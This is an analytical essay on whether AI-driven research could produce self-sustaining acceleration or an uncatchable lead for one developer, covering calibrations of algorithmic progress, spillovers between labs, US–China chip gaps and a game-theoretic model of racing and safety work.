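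The 9% is also an average over a year or more of progress, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earliest. Suppose the first eight points multiplied engineers' productivity by 1.5 and the next eight multiplied it by another 2.7, for the same fourfold total. Each early point would then have added about 5% and each recent one about 13%, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

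Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are still improving at the old rate, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The most awkward problem concerns the 6.5 points, because better algorithms may help much only if developers also keep buying computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for the initial training of models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from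 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* above 100 has no effect unless training compute also increases.

If reality is anything like this, a loop that looked strong while spending was rising could stall when spending stopped. Another explanation is more consistent with a runaway. Developers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they knew such runs were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for different ones.

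### Naam's estimate and Tadepalli's

In a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15/9). Fairly small changes to how one counts research productivity are enough to produce this difference.

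The 9% figure is based on treating a fourfold gain for engineers as a fourfold gain for research. But research needs more than engineers' time, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it will usually speed up by less. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the fourfold gain applies only to that third, research as a whole becomes about 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as productive. That is a gain of 3% per index point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself.

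Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research response from budgets. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on each input does equal good, so the share of the budget spent on AI agents shows how much research would respond to having more of them. Older data on the trade-off between bigger models and longer running times imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more agents of the same quality. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to running agents, but if it were 10%, one point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%. The loop would then need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, the same range Naam gives.

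Naam's figure is therefore quite plausible, and 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. But budgets can change quickly. If the share going to agents rose to half, the same calculation would give 7.5% to 15% per point, so the upper end would reach the threshold even if each agent were no more useful. A tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms would also cut Naam's multiples by about half. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too.

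Tadepalli's estimates come closer to the threshold. He estimates that each doubling of research brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks (0.60 to 8.22). Both numbers must be above one for acceleration to sustain itself. When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, this happens in 49% of cases. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

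His estimate for the ceiling uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He combines the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths to estimate how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. For example, if half as many research tasks take over two hours as take over one, doubling the horizon from one hour to two halves the share that AI can't do.

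The 49% is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the loop is strong enough today. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if capability and efficiency continued to respond to research as they have so far, and the two answers could easily differ. His model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so 49% is not the probability of a runaway in the real world.

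### What the capability trends show

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The calibration would predict roughly this rise even if feedback added nothing unusual. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year add about 7 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and growth at that rate adds another 9 to 10.5 points. The total of 16 to 17.5 points is slightly more than the observed rise, and over half of that total comes from larger training runs.

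A steady slope is also some evidence that the feedback strength has been below one. The index rises in a straight line when algorithms and training compute grow exponentially. Research inputs were growing throughout this period, so a feedback strength above one should have made the slope steeper. But data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. If compute has grown more slowly than before, algorithms must have improved faster than the calibration assumes, and this would not be visible in the slope. If the feedback strength rose above one only a few months ago, the slope would also have barely changed yet.

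Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth sped up once and then held steady, which looks more like the result of a new training method or a jump in spending than a runaway process, in which growth would keep speeding up.

A change in one company's slope is harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were almost level on Epoch's index in November 2026. Anthropic had previously been behind, so Mowshowitz thinks a change in its trend line might partly reflect catching up. This seems right, and is a good reason to look for acceleration in the best score from any developer.

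METR's time horizons show a similar trend up to the point where they stop being reliable. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The acceleration is real, but spending was rising steeply at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much AI itself contributed.

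METR also can't yet tell whether the pace has changed again. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, and a runaway would appear first in models with horizons that long.

### What the companies report about their own research

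Evidence from inside the companies is closer to the research response, the term that nobody has measured. All of it is self-reported.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, however. Naam points out that, in the same data, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but completed none of it entirely on its own.

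These figures make it hard to believe that the research response is still what it was in 2024. But they measure how much Claude does, while the calibration depends on how much more research gets done. Eight times as many lines of code could mean eight times as many useful experiments, or longer programs and the same number of good ideas. A developer might let Claude lead a quarter of its work because Claude is cheaper than an engineer, even if this barely speeds up research.

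Anthropic's comparison of research judgement is more informative, because poor judgement is one of the possible bottlenecks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. On other research tasks, according to system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but often fail at complicated debugging. But Cunningham and colleagues worry that returns to optimisation will diminish quickly, because AI may soon run out of improvements it can make.

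Among OpenAI researchers using coding agents, the median used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices by mid-August 2026, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents were still doing less total work than the human staff, but by early September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

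The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. OpenAI says the increase coincided with both wider use of its coding agent and more available computing power, so the effects of feedback and spending are again hard to separate, this time within a single company.

OpenAI's results on its own research tasks are less impressive. Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. If failures were independent, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row about 22% of the time. The models reached 80% success only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes or less, whereas in METR's tests Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of about three hours. The OpenAI models' results in July were no better than their average for the first seven months of the year.

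Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the tasks aren't the same. His comparison is good evidence against AI soon doing AI research without people. It is weaker evidence about the feedback, because an agent that needs help every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster. The flat result for July is also ambiguous. OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents harder work as the agents improve, so July's tasks may have been harder than January's tasks of the same length.

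In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to passages of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes. Astra is the first model released outside the company to reach that level. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The tests include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model.

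Of these, the training test comes closest to measuring the input used in the calibration, because a shorter training time is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. But gains on a small model may not carry over to a large one. The rating also covers only what Astra can do at one moment, so it can't show whether OpenAI's growth rate would rise or fall with a fixed budget.

### Measurements that would settle the question

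Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, while knowing everything else in his model would remove only 24%. The acceleration occurs in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Developers could supply much of what is missing without giving away how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask for several kinds of data:

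- **The computing power used to train each new model.** Outsiders could compare this with the model's scores to see how fast algorithms are improving. Published figures have been poor since 2024.
- **The split of research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents.** This would replace the invented 10% in the budget calculation above with a real number.
- **Randomised trials of how much better models help researchers.** A company could give some teams a new model and others one that scores five points lower. At the threshold, the better model would make research about twice as productive (1.15^5 ≈ 2). At 9% a point, the gain would be only about 54%.
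- **The effect of more researchers without more chips.** The ideal is to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or twice of both. If extra researchers would add little without extra chips, extra AI researchers probably would too.

OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful for this because it changes smoothly and isn't tied to a set of test questions that models eventually master. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the values,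 because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Even with perfect perplexity figures, outsiders couldn't work out the rate of efficiency progress unless OpenAI also published how much computing power it used to train each model.

The most direct test would be for a developer to freeze its staff, chips and research budget for six months while its researchers kept adopting the latest models. Suppose its algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year when the freeze began. With a feedback strength of 0.6, the growth rate of efficiency would be about 18% lower after six months, and with a strength of 1.2 it would be about 12% higher. A company that fears its rivals is unlikely to volunteer for this, but a limit on computing power for all developers would produce some of the same evidence. Either test would require measuring the growth rate much more precisely than anyone does now.

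## Whether a leader pulls away or is caught

AI research could pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration without any developer gaining a lead that its rivals can't close. Such a lead is the second meaning of "escape velocity". Whether a developer gains one depends partly on the strength of the feedback and partly on spillovers, meaning how much of each advance reaches its rivals and how soon.

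### What three months are worth

The table shows how many times as capable a leader is as a follower that has the same staff and chips and moves along the same path three months later. It assumes the growth law from earlier, *dA/dt* = *A*^*E*.

| Feedback strength | Now | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
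| 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 12 | – |

With a strength of 1.5, the leader's capability after 1.9 years is 1/0.05² = 400. The follower is three months behind, so its capability is 1/0.175² ≈ 33, and the ratio between them is about 12. With a strength of 0.5 and the same three-month lead, the ratio eventually falls close to 1.

The follower stays exactly three months behind in every row, so a steady lag in months can occur at any feedback strength, including one that produces a runaway.

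The lag grows if the follower has fewer inputs. Suppose a follower starts level with the leader but has only half the staff and chips. It takes twice as long to reach any given level of capability, whatever the feedback strength, so after one year it is six months behind. If the feedback strength is 0.5, the leader never becomes more than four times as capable as the follower, but if it is 1.5, the leader is about 110 times as capable after 1.9 years.

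### How advances leak

Spillovers can limit the leader's relative advantage even in the runaway case. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.5 and the follower stops doing research, but half of every advance the leader makes reaches it immediately. When the leader's capability reaches 400, the follower's is about 200, so the leader is only twice as capable instead of 12 times. If a tenth of every advance leaked, the ratio could never exceed ten.

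The leaks have to be fast, however. If the same half arrived a month late, the leader would be 6.7 times as capable after 1.9 years, and the ratio would still be rising. By then the leader would be doubling its capability in under two weeks, so a month-old secret would be worth much less.

Most of these examples of leaks come from Arbel and Tokson:

- **Publication.** Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.
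- **Copying from outputs.** Anthropic has reported campaigns of this kind, called distillation, by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **Staff moves.** Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made job offers of up to $1 billion to individual researchers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.
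- **Theft.** Intruders have stolen proprietary data from at least one major AI company, and other thefts may have gone unnoticed.

Leaks also run from followers to leaders. Meta reportedly set up engineering teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

Most of these channels would probably narrow if one developer began to pull away. It could stop publishing and keep its best model for its own researchers, leaving rivals no outputs to copy. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would know enough to be worth hiring away. Theft is the exception, because someone who stole the model would get all the accumulated progress at once. So we can't assume that advances will keep reaching rivals at today's rate during a runaway.

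### A field can run away when no developer does

Spillovers, where one developer's gains lead to gains at another, make an uncatchable lead less likely but self-sustaining acceleration more likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows this by extending its reproduction number to several developers. Each developer has one number for how strongly its gains lead to further gains inside the company, and others for how strongly they lead to gains at each of the other developers.

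Suppose there are two developers. A gain of one unit at either leads to 0.7 units at the same developer in the next cycle and 0.5 at its rival. Alone, each developer's gains would fade from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and so on. Together, the total grows from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44:

| | First developer | Second developer | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one cycle | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
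| After two cycles | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.04 |

The field is running away while the gap between its members almost disappears. With two identical developers, the total grows if the two numbers add up to more than one, here 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The gap grows only if the first number minus the second is more than one, here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. An uncatchable lead is therefore harder to get than self-sustaining acceleration, and more leakage moves the two further apart. (For any number of developers, Burtsev arranges the numbers in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is 1.2 in this example.)

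He compares three illustrative networks. In each, the times run until the first developer reaches AGI, and from then until the first reaches superintelligence:

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reproduction numbers | Leader 1.00, others lower | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Transfer between developers | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
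| Delay before a gain helps research | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years from AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Burtsev's scenarios here, like his earlier ones, are not forecasts. He also varies effort, delay and transfer together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. But the open ecosystem beats the closed laboratories despite less effort and a longer delay, so strong transfer must be the main reason. Among the closed laboratories, the gap between developers gradually widens.

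This makes the feedback loop harder to regulate. An inspector who measured each company in the open ecosystem separately would find every reproduction number below one and might wrongly conclude that there was no runaway process.

### How often the lead changes hands

So far, the lead has changed hands often and by small margins. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026. They held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

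Seven weeks makes leadership look more fragile than it is, because a company often overtakes its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026:

| Company | Times it held the lead | Days each time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 72, 200, 216, 180 |
| Anthropic | 2, plus a third from June 2026 | 40, 84 |
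| Google DeepMind | 2 | 16, 23 |

OpenAI led on about 80% of the days from February 2024 to June 2026, but seldom by much. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, its margin was less than three points, or about ten weeks of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level that month. Many margins are smaller than the index's uncertainty, and Epoch's two lists differ on whether Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026.

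This is good evidence that no company has begun to pull away in the models it releases, but weaker evidence about the models companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and six weeks is almost as long as the typical lead.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a useful gauge of how fast capability spreads. Chinese companies make most of the best ones, so how far open models are behind the leaders is largely how far China is behind.

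Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates the position of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

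| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | To October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber | Models from April to June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
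| Open and closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 and American models, general ability | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |

The lags show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber had narrowed, but Epoch's October figure, which comes from a different set of tests, is near the top of AISI's range.

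In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model at its release.

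These lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader that wants to use its advantage cares more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 puts this forward-looking lag at about 8.6 to 8.8 months for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. This is longer than the backward-looking lags because Mythos Preview was a big jump, and Kimi K3 still hadn't matched it three months later. The figure depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and an early score for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 almost two points higher, which might lower the figure by a month or two.

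A small difference in scores can easily hide several months of progress, which may be why Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all this. The report describes the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). In the Stanford report, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in early 2025, but on Epoch's index it was three points below o1 and about four months behind.

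### The gap in chips

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China, which it considers worth one to two years. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026:

- With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China.
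- With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add about ten times as much.
- If the US government allowed exports of advanced chips, the American advantage would shrink to about twofold.

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. Kimi K3 came out only about five points behind the best American model. Spillovers could explain much of that difference. But a country's total compute isn't the same as the compute in its largest training run, since several American companies split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers.

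If the United States keeps adding chips faster than China, the example of the follower with half the inputs suggests that China's lag in months should start to grow. It hasn't clearly done so yet, perhaps because leaks are making up for the missing chips, or because the chips bought under the newest spending plans haven't affected the models yet.

### Locking in a lead with money

Even if AI models converge in capability, a leader might still pull away by earning more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues this using a model of two blocs that compete in AI capability, in using AI across the economy and in computing infrastructure. In the model, a leader has a decisive economic advantage once its income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing.

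A leader could pull away through an intelligence explosion, a "development flywheel" or a "hardware moat". In a development flywheel, customers' use of AI produces data that improves the models, which attracts more use. In a hardware moat, the leader spends its higher income on chips, which increase its income further.

Between 40% and 60% of the 4,000 simulations ended in a decisive advantage, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly the blocs could adjust their capital. The median time to reach one was about ten years through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years through accumulation. Feedback at the frontier was involved in 96% of the decisive outcomes, and only 82 runs, about 2% of the total, reached one through accumulation alone, nearly all through the hardware moat. These shares depend on the range of assumptions in the simulations, so they aren't probabilities.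 Still, they give fairly weak support to the idea that money alone would lock in a lead.

The hardware moat has a threshold much like the one for research. The moat exists only if returns to chips are increasing, meaning that 1% more chips bring in more than 1% more revenue. Suppose the leader has three times the follower's revenue and both spend the same share of it on their next set of chips. If 1% more chips bring in 1.2% more revenue, the leader will have 3.7 times the follower's revenue after one round, 4.9 times after two and 6.7 times after three. If 1% more chips bring in only 0.8% more revenue, the ratio falls to 2.4, then 2.0, then 1.8.

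A leader might pull away if a shortage of chips lets the richest buyer shut the others out. But leaks help rivals build similar models, and those rivals will compete on price. According to AISI, a long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic's revenue has passed an annual rate of $65 billion, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest open models as capable of many of the coding tasks that earned it.

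Investors' money also weakens the moat for now. Companies such as Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and China has no equivalent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Stanford put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026), more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue. A developer that is behind can raise some of that money to buy chips its own revenue couldn't pay for. This helps American followers catch American leaders, but it helps Chinese companies that can't legally buy the best chips much less. If investors lost patience and developers had to rely on their own revenue, the moat would matter more.

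The same work finds that a follower should respond early. Slowing the leader's research and access to infrastructure prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the accumulation cases, even when the follower waited until the leader had five times its income. It worked in only 12% of the intelligence explosion cases. The model leaves out allies, other countries and military power. An advantage in infrastructure also need not favour the United States, since China is very good at building it.

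### What to do with a year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what a country would do after reaching AGI with a one-year lead. Every rival would learn from its success that AGI was possible and roughly how to build it, so they would all hurry to build their own. The winner could sabotage their projects by hacking, bomb them, share the technology or just enjoy a year of rapid growth until the others caught up. Gwern suspects that many advocates have no plan, and that a government would choose the easiest stopgap over any plan they did have. Asking the AGI for ideas wouldn't help if the government refused to carry out the ones that might work.

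Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose original purpose was to beat Hitler to the bomb. Once it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb program, the project's leaders should have considered that American possession of the bomb would lead the Soviet Union to want one too.

It is hardest to say what a leader should do with its lead if feedback is weak. With a feedback strength of one half, a year's lead is worth less and less over time, and attacking a nuclear power to preserve it would be absurd. Strong feedback gives the leader more options, because a year could make it hundreds of times as capable as its rival. But it would still have to stop the rival, make a deal with it, or build something that stays useful after the rival catches up, such as better defences. Aschenbrenner proposes making China an offer from a position of strength, which is at least a plan, though it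 depends on China accepting the offer rather than attacking first.

### Signs that leads are widening

The lags are short today, and several kinds of data would show whether that was changing:

- **The gap in points as well as in months.** At 14 points a year, a follower five months behind is about six points behind. If the leader's pace doubled and the follower stayed five months behind, the gap would grow to about 12 points. A widening gap in points with a steady lag would suggest that progress was speeding up for everyone. A widening lag would suggest that the follower was short of inputs or that fewer advances were leaking.
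- **The date on which someone matches Mythos Preview.** The trend for Chinese models that scaling01 fitted reaches its estimated score between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. If no Chinese model has matched it by the summer of 2027, the lead has probably grown.
- **Longer company leads with larger margins.** A company that stayed on top for a year, with the runner-up eight or ten points behind, would be doing something that none has done since GPT-4.
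- **When companies first use their models internally.** Public rankings would miss a developer that kept its best model for its own research. Companies could report the date on which their researchers began using each model, along with its score, even if they never released it.
- **How much one developer's advance helps the others.** Burtsev lists this among the quantities that researchers need to measure. One approach would be to track how long rivals take to reproduce a new method, such as the four months between o1 and R1. If that time lengthened while the leader's own development cycle shortened, leaks would be losing their power to hold the field together.
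- **Where the money for chips comes from.** If the leading developer began to pay for its chips out of revenue while its rivals still depended on investors, the hardware moat would be a more serious possibility.

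## How much of the shortfall in safety work is due to rivalry

Developers are only a few months apart, which is when the arms-race view expects safety work to suffer most. Safety work does fall short. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven AI companies on their plans for managing existential risk. None got more than a D and five got an F, as Grey and Segerie report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They blame competitive pressure to release models before testing them properly and, separately, capabilities that appear sooner than experts expect and leave safety measures behind.

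On the arms-race view, a developer with no rivals would be careful, but on the runaway view, its safety work would still fall behind unless AI sped up safety research as much as capability research. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, developers do 30% as much safety work for each advance in capability as they did before, with or without rivals.

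Nobody has been able to watch a frontier developer work without rivals, so the best substitute is a model that contains both forces.

### A model with a race and a feedback loop

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Three companies go through it, each with its own models and computing power:

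- Each company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed it gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.
- Better models speed up capability research, which is ten times as productive at the end as at the start. More compute helps too, but four times as much only doubles the pace.
- Safety research adds knowledge at a steady rate per month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%.
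- A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there isn't one, a single company wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

The hazard at any moment is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF/dt*] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* is the danger of having systems of that capability in use, which builds up month by month. The term *k* is the danger of training something more capable, which depends on how far capability rises rather than on how long it takes.

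The runaway view's explanation already applies here, because AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. At full speed, the companies take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 months to cover the second half, which contains three quarters of the danger. Fifteen months of safety research reduce later hazards by about 72%, but three months reduce them by only another 23%.

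### The condition for one more month of delay

Slowing down lets safety knowledge build up before each level of capability arrives, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous systems. Let *V* be the net fall in total hazard over the period if all three companies take a month longer. A *V* of 1% raises the companies' chance of survival by about 1% of its current value, which is worth about as much to them as 1% more profit.

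Suppose first that one rule binds all three companies. One of them will win the prize however long they take, so the only drawback of waiting is that the profits come later. Gan assumes that each month of delay makes those profits worth 0.25% less to the companies, so they should accept another month whenever *V* is at least 0.25%.

A racing company that considers waiting a month by itself has more to lose:

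1. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs 0.25%.
2. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. Gan assumes that the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, so this costs about 2.5% of the company's expected value.
3. Its delay reduces total hazard by only *V*/3, because its two rivals haven't slowed down. They are safer by that amount too, but the company has no reason to count their benefit. This is the hazard externality.

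It should therefore wait only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. (Gan rounds this to 8.3%.) For *N* companies the condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. In the main scenario *V* is larger when companies put more compute into capability research, so they slow down until it has fallen to their threshold, and a company with a high threshold stops slowing down much sooner.

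| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

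Companies can finish with 0.06% of their compute because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by then 0.06% of it is more than a company's whole stock at the start. This assumes that investors keep paying for chips at the same rate for almost six years while companies hardly use them to build better models.

With fewer competitors, each company moves more slowly because it has fewer rivals to lose the prize to and bears more of the danger it creates. The thresholds are 5.0% for two companies and 10.6% for four. With four, the companies put everything except the 5% reserved for safety into capability research, leaving nothing for customers.

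A sole developer would have the same threshold as companies under a common rule, 0.25%. So in this model the arms-race view is right that a sole developer would be careful, even though AI speeds up its research as much as before. But Gan's developer is also patient and fully aware of the danger. If it lost 2.75% of its value for each month of delay instead of 0.25%, it would run a 33% risk of catastrophe even with no rival. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A company growing that fast might be very reluctant to lose a month even without competitors.

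### Why the contest explains 91% or 39%

The common rule works by removing both the contest and the hazard externality, so we can ask how much each contributes. This table gives the threshold for *V* and the resulting chance of catastrophe in each case:

| | Each company counts only its own benefit | Each company counts the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Contest** | 8.25%, catastrophe 75% | 2.75%, catastrophe 33% |
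| **No contest** | 0.75%, catastrophe 12% | 0.25%, catastrophe 6% |

Removing both the contest and the externality (top left to bottom right) lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If we remove the contest first, the risk falls by 63 points, or 91% of the total. If we remove the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the other 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. Counting only a third of the benefit triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65%.

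Rivalry accounts for 65% of the shortfall and the externality for the other 35%. The externality would exist even if three companies had no interest in beating each other, but both causes require more than one developer. The table doesn't show how much the runaway feedback adds, because AI speeds up research tenfold in all four cells.

### More safety research and less caution

In Gan's main scenario, safety research gets 5% of compute. If a regulator raises this to 25% for every company, racing companies increase capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

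The companies speed up because safety knowledge lowers the hazard, so another month of caution removes less of it. Their threshold is still 8.25%, so they no longer think the month is worth it. Something similar happens when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. In Gan's examples, speeding up cancels about 26% to 34% of the gain. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that includes safety audits. Gan concludes that the audits could likewise make AI safer, but wouldn't change the reward for arriving first.

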